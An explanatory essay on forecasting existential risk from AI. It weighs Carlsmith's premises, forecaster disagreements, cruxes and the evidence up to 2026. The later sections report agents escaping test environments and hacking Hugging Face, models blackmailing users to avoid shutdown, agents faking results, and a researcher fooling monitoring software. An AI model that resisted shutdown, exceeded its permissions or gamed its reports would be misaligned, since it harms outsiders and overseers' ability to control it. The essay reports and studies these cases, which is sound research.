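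The best-known real chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

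| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
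| Some of the AIs in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would have both the means and the motive to build such AI and would find a safe version much harder to make. Their figures for these three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens afterwards. Their last three figures multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's.

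Some of that gap reflects different values. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely an ethical question, because it concerns how bad a world run by AIs would be. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, their total would have risen to about 0.5%. The 5% for permanent loss of power matters more, and it isn't obviously unreasonable, since a trillion dollars of damage is roughly equal to six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of ending human power.

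Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also had some doubts about the whole picture because it seemed like "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

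Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power, not with their deaths. Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover would kill everyone could be added as another premise. Multiplying it by Carlsmith's original figures for the first five premises gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction.

### What can go wrong with multiplying

Anyone can make an outcome look less likely by splitting it into more steps, because each added step nearly always lowers the final estimate. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, an American election forecaster. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance of winning. By the following spring Trump had got through four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction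 markets gave Trump 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in such arguments. People forget that an outcome can come about in more than one way, so some of the listed steps aren't necessary. They also prefer moderate probabilities, and hesitate to write 95% even when it's right. And they don't revise the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. For example, a candidate who has won four stages that looked like coin tosses is probably stronger than people thought, and so has a better than even chance at the fifth. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference page on the same idea, adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find these arguments especially persuasive.

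Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's long list of things that would have to go right for frozen bodies to be revived. Kaufman replied that his figures did allow for the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. That is reasonable, since one surprising election can't show that a method is bad when things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

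But another reader pointed out how hard it is to do what Kaufman said he had done. By Kaufman's figures, a body had only about a 3% chance of being successfully frozen and kept frozen. If one was, it would probably be for a reason, such as freezing having become a big and successful industry. That would make nearly all the later steps more likely too, and Kaufman would have had to account for this across a list of about thirty steps.

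The superforecasters' answers may show this problem in practice. As a group, they put the chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises were true at 1%, five times what their figures for the separate premises imply. Part of the difference may come from the use of medians. The median for each premise can come from a different person, so multiplying the medians needn't give the median of what each person would have calculated.

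An argument with fewer premises is not automatically better. Carlsmith warns that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how much it assumes, and that some things do require many conditions. He also rewrote his own argument with three premises, and again as an argument that people will be fine. Both versions gave about the same answer as the original, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because he chose the new figures to agree with the old ones.

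### Survival as the long chain

The concerned group's main reply was that the sceptics had listed the wrong things. Teshi called the sceptics' reasoning "default-success", which assumes that people survive unless events A, B, C and D all happen, so every extra event makes extinction less likely. Teshi and many others in the concerned group reasoned by "default-failure", which assumes that people die out unless X, Y and Z all happen, so every extra requirement makes survival less likely.

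The table of six steps shows how much this choice affects the estimate. Six independent steps at 80% each have a 26% chance of all happening, so people have a 74% chance of surviving if extinction requires all six, but a 26% chance if survival does.

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives the fullest version of the argument that catastrophe is the default outcome. He wrote in reply to people who kept telling him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a narrow target of catastrophe through remarkable bad luck. He argued that survival is the narrow target, and listed more than a dozen things it requires. For example, at least one leading organisation must have enough time to make its AI safe before a rival overtakes it, and researchers must notice every fatal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must also tell real solutions from fake ones under great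 pressure, and nobody must leak the technology. He put the chance of disaster within our lifetimes above 90%.

His argument is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough. Such arguments can mislead people as easily as conjunctive ones. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that someone who slightly overestimates each of many dangers will greatly overestimate the total. Ten independent dangers of 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster, but if each is really 3%, the chance is 26%.

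A reader of Soares's post noticed that it also relies on an unlisted assumption, that an early AI that escaped human control would defeat humanity. The reader thought this quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor at science and mathematics because evolution never selected it for them. As a hint of what might happen, Bensinger pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about three days of playing against itself. The point about intelligence is plausible, but playing Go doesn't require building power stations or keeping them running. Default-failure can thus also depend on an unstated chain of events, in which an AI must want something incompatible with human life, escape human control and defeat humanity.

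In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to where Carlsmith's list stops. He argues that Carlsmith should ask whether people will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they will avoid one. A world that reached 2070 without a catastrophe, but with dangerous AIs still running, would pass only Carlsmith's test.

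### Steps that share a cause

Neither side can simply multiply the probabilities of the steps, because the steps aren't independent. Suppose humanity has to clear ten hurdles, and there is a 10% chance that people are very competent about AI. If they are, they have a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle. Otherwise, they have a 50% chance at each.

There is a 10% chance that competent people exist, and they would clear all ten hurdles about 60% of the time, so the chance of survival is about 6%. Averaging over both cases first gives a 54.5% chance of clearing any one hurdle, and multiplying ten such figures gives a 0.23% chance of survival, which is too low by a factor of about 26.

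A sceptic can make the same mistake. Suppose the hurdles are now steps towards extinction, and competence is replaced by a 10% chance that powerful AI is nearly impossible to control. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps gets a 0.23% chance of extinction, but the right answer is again about 6%.

Soares admits that his requirements are correlated, mostly through how competent people are, and that adding more of them can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged human competence. He is pessimistic about human competence too, citing the American government's early response to COVID-19, when it banned private tests and told people not to wear protective equipment. So his list adds less to his case than its length suggests, and most of his confidence comes from a low opinion of institutions. Someone who thinks governments usually respond well to danger,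 as several of the sceptics did, could accept his whole list and reach a very different forecast.

### Points at which people could intervene

In one version of default-success, people would have several chances to prevent a disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The conclusion is that people can prevent the disaster because they could intervene at each of these points.

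The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, which was that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (By 2023 Schmidt was worried about AI and extinction, though mainly because of how people might misuse it.)

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are much less promising than the decision whether to build it. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion or impersonate people to obtain what nobody meant to give it. This is a fair answer to Schmidt, but it is less convincing about the automated economy, because being persuasive doesn't produce robots, and an AI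 that still depended on human workers could not safely wipe them out.

But people might automate the economy without any persuasion, because it is profitable. They would do it through thousands of separate decisions by companies, each of which might look sensible, and perhaps no one would ever decide whether humanity should depend on machines. A forecaster also needs to know whether people will prevent a disaster, not only whether they can.

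Failures at the checkpoints share causes too. If people had an independent 50% chance of stopping at each of the five, a disaster would have only a 3% chance of getting past them all. But a company that keeps building at one checkpoint because a rival might overtake it will probably keep building at the next for the same reason.

Carlsmith thinks frightening AI failures could make people hold back from AI, as they have from human cloning and, after well-known accidents, nuclear power, perhaps enough to avert catastrophe. This would be less likely if AI improved very fast, if safer systems were more expensive or less useful, or if an AI behaved well until it could get away with behaving badly.

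### Wesley and Blake on complexity

Wesley and Blake spent one of their calls trying to find out why they started from such different assumptions. Wesley described a car that keeps speeding up on a highway because the accelerator is stuck and the driver can't use the brakes. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed. Wesley couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but expected it to happen unless somebody fixed the engine. Someone who looked only at how far the driver had come without crashing would predict more of the same. Wesley didn't think forecasters who reasoned like this about AI were being stupid, but thought the two sides disagreed about whether the situation was stable.

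Blake accepted Wesley's car comparison up to a point and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but replied that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake also saw something "pre-Copernican" in the idea that the most dangerous moment in history falls in our own lifetimes. This is a good objection if the danger is the same along the whole road. But Wesley's car is accelerating, so the next few miles may be much more dangerous than the last few thousand. And if AI is what makes this century unusual, it is no great coincidence that the people worrying about it are alive at the same time as the people building it.

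Wesley then asked whether people would survive the arrival of an alien species that is far cleverer than humans and finds oxygen poisonous. If Blake thought they would, the two disagreed about how hard people are to kill. If not, they disagreed about whether AI would be anything like the aliens. Blake agreed that this was the right way to divide the question but wouldn't rule out either answer. Wesley couldn't see how that uncertainty, together with Blake's doubts about safeguards, led to a forecast of about one in a thousand.

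The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If the future is too complicated to predict, Wesley asked, why should people be fine in 99% of the futures nobody predicted? Wesley pointed out that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, there would hardly ever be any people.

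Wesley was right that complexity makes all forecasts less certain, not just the gloomy ones. But a random arrangement of atoms is a poor starting point, because the future begins with eight billion people who want to stay alive and try to fix what threatens them. Humans have lasted about 3,000 centuries, which suggests a background extinction risk of around 0.03% a century. That is a reasonable place for Blake to start, and Blake's final forecast of 0.2% for AI alone was several times higher. But people have never shared the planet with anything cleverer than themselves, so their record of fixing problems is weak evidence that they could handle an AI able to outwit them.

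### An example is not a prediction

Sceptics often ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone, and when someone answers with a story about engineered viruses, they call it far-fetched. In much of this argument, the two sides misunderstand each other. Teshi, who at one point put the chance of extinction at around 60%, explained that this wasn't a strong claim about any particular pathway. A story about how a catastrophe could happen is a poor basis for a probability, a point that Pascal, also from the concerned group, listed among the sceptics' best arguments.

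Suppose an AI has to get through three stages to wipe out humanity, and each stage has five independent ways through, each with a 20% chance of working. Any particular route, meaning one way through each stage, has a 0.8% chance of working. But the AI has a 67% chance of finding at least one way through each stage, and a 30% chance of getting through all three. Proof that a particular route is very unlikely is therefore almost no evidence about the total. But if a stage has only one way through, an objection to that way applies to every route. This is why the sceptics' doubts about whether an AI would want people dead matter more than their doubts about any particular weapon.

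The physicist Leo Szilard was right about a general claim even though his specific examples were wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a way to do it, a chain reaction in which each splitting atom sets off others. He then spent years testing elements that didn't work. Uranium did, and the first reactor ran in 1942. But Szilard could rely on well-tested physics, and we have forgotten most of the inventors who had equally bold ideas and were wrong about everything.

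Stories are still a good way to find weaknesses while there is time to do something about them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay, asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and then looks for scenarios that could have led there. The exercise can't show how likely failure is, because it begins by assuming failure.

### When vagueness is fair

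People who expect AI to defeat humanity often argue that a forecaster can sometimes predict the result without knowing how it will happen, just as anyone can predict that a beginner will lose to a leading chess program without naming the winning moves. But the chess prediction is safe because programs have beaten so many people, and because both players start with the same pieces. With a large enough head start, a strong human player can still beat the best programs. In a conflict with AI, humanity would start with control of nearly everything, and no such conflict has been observed.

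It is reasonable to predict extinction without saying how it would happen if there is separate evidence for that outcome, but not if the prediction would fit anything that might happen. Suppose someone argues that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was sure of winning. On that view, an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is safe. But the person making this argument can't then treat good behaviour as a sign of cunning, and needs some other observation that would count against the theory.

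Blake's appeal to unknown possibilities has the same weakness. It is hard to say what evidence would disprove the claim that people will survive in some way nobody can describe.

Swoboda and colleagues find a similar fault in another popular argument, that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness, so we should work on those and not worry about superintelligence. When critics suggest a disaster that doesn't seem to involve a human failing, the argument's defenders can always find a failing by tracing the decisions back far enough. The claim is then true of every technology and gives no guidance about any of them.

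### Reasoning without observations

The sceptics also distrusted long arguments about things nobody has observed. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Blake thought that theories usually fail when tested against reality, unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Stella, from the concerned group, granted that arguments with many steps, no direct evidence and vague terms such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

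This was a fair description of part of the case in late 2023. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them, but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. Researchers have since demonstrated some of the behaviour that was missing.

Every past prediction of human extinction has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence against new predictions than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a correct one. Predictions of smaller disasters are a better test, and their record is mixed.

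The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and an engineer can use physics to calculate what load will break a bridge. AI extinction has neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published figures are personal judgements that only look like measurements. They think governments should not base policy on them.

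They also doubt that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events, because nobody can check whether it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters. If 1% is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true figure is 0.01%, there is a 99% chance that none will. So if none of them happened, that would do little to show whether the forecaster was right or had exaggerated the danger a hundredfold.

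This is a strong argument against treating either 0.12% or 20% as a measurement. It doesn't favour the sceptics, since a very low number needs as much support as a high one. It also doesn't show that people should stop estimating, because a government that allows or forbids companies to build powerful AI is acting on some view of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to see where people disagree.

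### The burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

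Bensinger put the second view to Carlsmith in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Giving catastrophe by 2070 a 5% chance means being 95% confident that it won't happen, which seemed to Bensinger "an awful lot of confidence". But people are rightly more than 95% confident that many things won't happen in the next fifty years. High confidence is a problem only if too little evidence supports it, and how much is enough depends on background assumptions that the two groups don't share.

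In forecasting, then, neither side is right by default. The sceptics have to justify their 0.12%, which amounts to odds of more than 800 to 1 against, just as Soares has to justify his 90%.

Deciding what to do is different, because mistakes in one direction may be much worse than mistakes in the other. A company has to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, and regulators don't have to prove that it will kill people. Someone could think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and still want AI developers to meet the same kind of standard.

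## What the sceptics said would change their minds, and what has happened

The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning, but they said they would worry more if they saw real AI systems do dangerous things. The 2023 study recorded which demonstrations would count, how likely each side thought they were by 2030, and how much difference they would make.

### The strongest shared crux

Participants and moderators thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned 33 of the most promising into questions and gave participants ten minutes to forecast each, with about an hour for each of four more detailed questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and what their forecast of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if that event happened.

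The crux that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude, by the end of 2030, that the best AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help, acquire resources effectively, and stop people from deactivating them "in the wild". METR, which was then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

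The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's existing forecast.

The figures also show how early the sceptics expected warnings to come. By Bayes' rule, the chance of such a finding by 2030, in a world where AI does go on to cause a catastrophe, is:

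1% × 1% ÷ 0.1% = 10%

So the median sceptic thought METR would probably find nothing like this by 2030, even if AI was going to destroy humanity this century. This calculation is rough because it treats three medians as one person's opinions. A sceptic with these views could learn a lot from a positive finding but almost nothing from the lack of one.

The concerned group, by contrast, would lower its median forecast from 25% to about 23% if 2030 arrived without the finding, because AI would have improved for years without these abilities appearing. For example, two participants, Blake and Yael, gave forecasts of 0.2% and 22.9%. A positive finding would move them further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%, while the absence of one would bring them closer, to 0.196% and 19.4%. Both thought a positive finding unlikely, so on average they could expect to end up about a percentage point closer.

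That was enough to make it the best crux in the study. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs, this question would reduce the disagreement more than any other. The next-best question ranked first in only seven pairs.

James was the only sceptic who doubted that the three abilities would be very dangerous. James thought a model might barely have them, might never use them outside a test, and might not harm anyone if it did. James also expected the discovery of a model with these abilities to make people work harder on safety. Some of the concerned group had similar thoughts. Zoe would have become a bit less worried, because the discovery would show that people were testing AI well enough to find the problem. Xander, however, would have forecast a risk ten percentage points higher, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner.

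### Other warning signs

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk forecast if it happens | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election by itself | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
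| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI because it sought power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

Nothing in the table would raise the median sceptic's forecast much above 1%. Each side would also revise its forecast most if people like themselves changed their minds. A large shift in safety researchers' views would cut the concerned group's forecast to about a quarter of its original level but would not change the median sceptic's.

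The concerned group's figures are less stable than they look. Their median forecast of catastrophe rose to 37% on a ten-minute version of the question about deadly events, but fell to 17% on the fuller version, below where they had started. Presumably some of them thought a disaster people survived would frighten governments into acting.

Laboratory demonstrations of instrumental convergence would not have changed the view of the median member of either group at all. FRI asked about four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields pursuing sub-goals such as acquiring resources. Ume, from the concerned group, thought this would be easy to demonstrate. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed one paper claiming to show it and expected more, but thought people would respond by not trusting AI to act by itself. Gus was wrong about that response, because by 2026 AI companies were giving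 a large share of their engineering work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The sceptics wanted demonstrations that AI could do these things against people trying to stop it. An experiment in which a model resists shutdown wouldn't have been enough.

### How much of the crux has come true

METR came close to answering this in the spring of 2026. It examined whether the most capable agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start and maintain a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not make it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company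 that was actively investigating, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

The evidence on copying is partly positive, since an agent that can start a small unauthorised deployment has some of the necessary skill. The blog Live in the Future reports a much larger rise in self-replication, from 6% to 81%, but such a figure depends heavily on how well the computers involved were defended. It also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed self-replication from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safety rules. That was a policy decision and is poor evidence for or against the ability itself.

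Agents have also acquired resources, in a limited sense. METR's records of misbehaviour include agents that obtained or used resources they weren't meant to have. But using a computer without permission to finish a task is much easier than building up money and hardware that nobody can take away.

Agents still lacked the last ability, avoiding deactivation, because a company that tried hard could shut them down. The 2023 question required all three abilities, so the right answer in the spring of 2026 was no. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

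A sceptic needn't wait for the official answer before updating their forecast. If someone with the median sceptical views of 2023 now thinks there is an even chance that METR will make the finding in time, their forecast should be the average of 1% (if it does) and 0.1% (if it doesn't), which is 0.55%. They should therefore already have raised it more than fivefold. They could avoid raising it only by deciding, as James did, that the finding would mean less than they used to think.

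METR's staff acknowledge that its report has limits. Companies could withdraw without anyone knowing or redact information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but arrangements like these seem more likely to hide bad news than good.

### What agents did outside the laboratory

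A different sort of evidence came in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from the isolated environment in which the company was testing it and hacked a technology start-up, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. The start-up was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small research group called the AI Futures Project, told senators that about a thousand agents were involved and that the agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

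Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed in July, in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. According to the company, the models ran without the safeguards that come with its released versions, as is standard in such tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

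That excuse does not apply to a British government evaluation in which the testers deliberately gave the model internet access. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, then widened the search to 481 million and found no more. That makes about one case per 120 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to break into anything, so the rate among models that had the chance must be higher. The first search also showed that an automated check can overlook a real case. METR had meanwhile documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face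 incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, including some in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures the real issues in these incidents. That is a fair criticism of the word, which suggests a machine rebelling against its masters. Still, the agents kept pursuing a task after reaching limits that people had set, and outsiders suffered as a result. The extinction argument requires only that an AI disregard people, not that it rebel, and these incidents are small examples of such disregard.

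### Whether any of this shows a motive

Most of the evidence so far shows AIs ignoring limits to finish a task, which is different from having a lasting desire for power. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, sometimes egregious ones, to finish or to look as though they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

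The artificial scenarios are more alarming. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. They add four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Such experiments show what a model can be led to do in a situation designed to invite it, but not that it keeps the same aim from one situation to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in the company's models, only limited misalignment that depended on context.

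Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would know if a model had a settled goal of this sort. Models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so their behaviour in tests may soon be almost no guide to what they would do elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies models that deceive people in pursuit of their own goals. He writes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that such worries are no longer "confined to thought experiments".

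More encouragingly, METR found in the spring that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so people can read their reasoning. One of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the scheme almost at once if it had also been reading the researcher's notes. Kokotajlo thinks the advantage of readable reasoning is already disappearing.

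In early 2026, people could still follow much of the models' reasoning, so the lack of evidence for a power-seeking motive was fairly informative. It will become less informative if models learn to think without writing anything down.

### How the forecasts of AI progress fared

The sceptics also relied on dangerous AI being a long way off, and the evidence so far supports them much less on this point. In the XPT, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in 2035. Experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

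In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of the XPT questions that had resolved by then. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
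| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The climate questions are evidence against concluding that the experts understand technology better and should therefore be believed about extinction too. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity sold for $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts (different people for different subjects) expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and AI happened to be the one where change was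 fast.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions had little or no relationship to their beliefs about the long-term risk of extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a weak test, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Two crude formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than individual forecasters. Still, it means nobody can dismiss the sceptics' view of extinction just by citing the Olympiad, or defend it just by citing their reputation.

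Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. When Epoch AI checked a survey's predictions for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. That miss matters because an agent would need hacking skill, among others, to copy itself onto other people's computers.

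### Newer forecasts

More recent forecasts mostly concern when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which will question AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In its early results, experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed and size of those effects.

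In 2023 the median sceptic said that a breakthrough in AI forecasting skill by 2030 would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. FRI later surveyed superforecasters about when AI would beat them at forecasting, and published the results in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that FRI's summary lost the nuance of the full report, and argues for combining people with AI. That advice is sensible, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in giving it.

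Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn reports that Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. He also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-verified proof.

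The median sceptic had given AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, and expected such a success to make hardly any difference to the danger. Sceptics who said in 2023 that clever mathematics would not be a warning sign deserve some credit for consistency, and they aren't making an excuse when they say so now.

Question 51 of the XPT will be a harder test. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

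### Which objections the new evidence touches

Faster AI progress most directly weakens the argument from long timelines. A median date of 2450 for AI to displace humans was always hard to reconcile with a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, and it is harder now. Kim's doubt that AI would speed up AI research also looks weaker, though Kim allowed for an exception if AI researchers became much cheaper than human ones. Dean's point that factories and data centres take years to build still stands, as does the sceptics' belief that AI's physical skills would lag behind.

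The sceptics' own figures allow a rough estimate of how far this should move their forecast of extinction. The median sceptic gave a 7.6% chance of severe harm from AI before 2100 and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, a ratio of about 63 to 1. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm over the next thousand years at 30%. If AI now develops so fast that all of that risk falls before 2100, and the ratio stays the same, their forecast of existential catastrophe rises to about 0.5%.

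That is four times their old figure and about a fortieth of the concerned group's 20%. The ratio might not stay the same, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. But a sceptic who accepts all the news about AI progress can still end up below 1%. To go much higher, they would have to change their minds about what an AI would want or how well people would defend themselves.

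The sceptics have some evidence on their side about defence. They expected alarming behaviour to provoke a response, and within days of the Hugging Face attack a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. But the bill may not become law, and Kokotajlo complains that METR got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several incidents there. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed to the same hearing that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do, and these are hard to get if investigators don't have access.

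The incidents also fit Kim's expectation that the first AIs to cause trouble would be too weak to get far. People get a warning when agents break into a company's systems and are caught. Pascal worried about later systems that would be clever enough to wait, and we can't tell from today's agents whether that will happen.

The incidents fit what both sides predicted about motive. Eve thought that an AI with a bounded goal would at worst take harmful shortcuts, such as theft, while Wesley thought the same shortcuts would become catastrophic in a powerful enough system. Both would have expected agents to break into computers to finish a task. They disagreed about what such an agent would do with vastly more power, which no agent has had.

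Almost no evidence so far bears on the objections about space and about other species. An agent that hacks a start-up during a test has no use for farmland and no control over whether anyone lives or dies, so its behaviour can't show whether a superintelligence would strip the Earth before leaving it or set aside a billionth of its resources for people. Researchers could run more relevant experiments, testing whether a model stops seeking resources once it has enough to finish its task, and whether it will give up a little progress towards its goal to help someone who can do nothing for it in return. They would also have to check whether the results stayed the same as the model became more capable.
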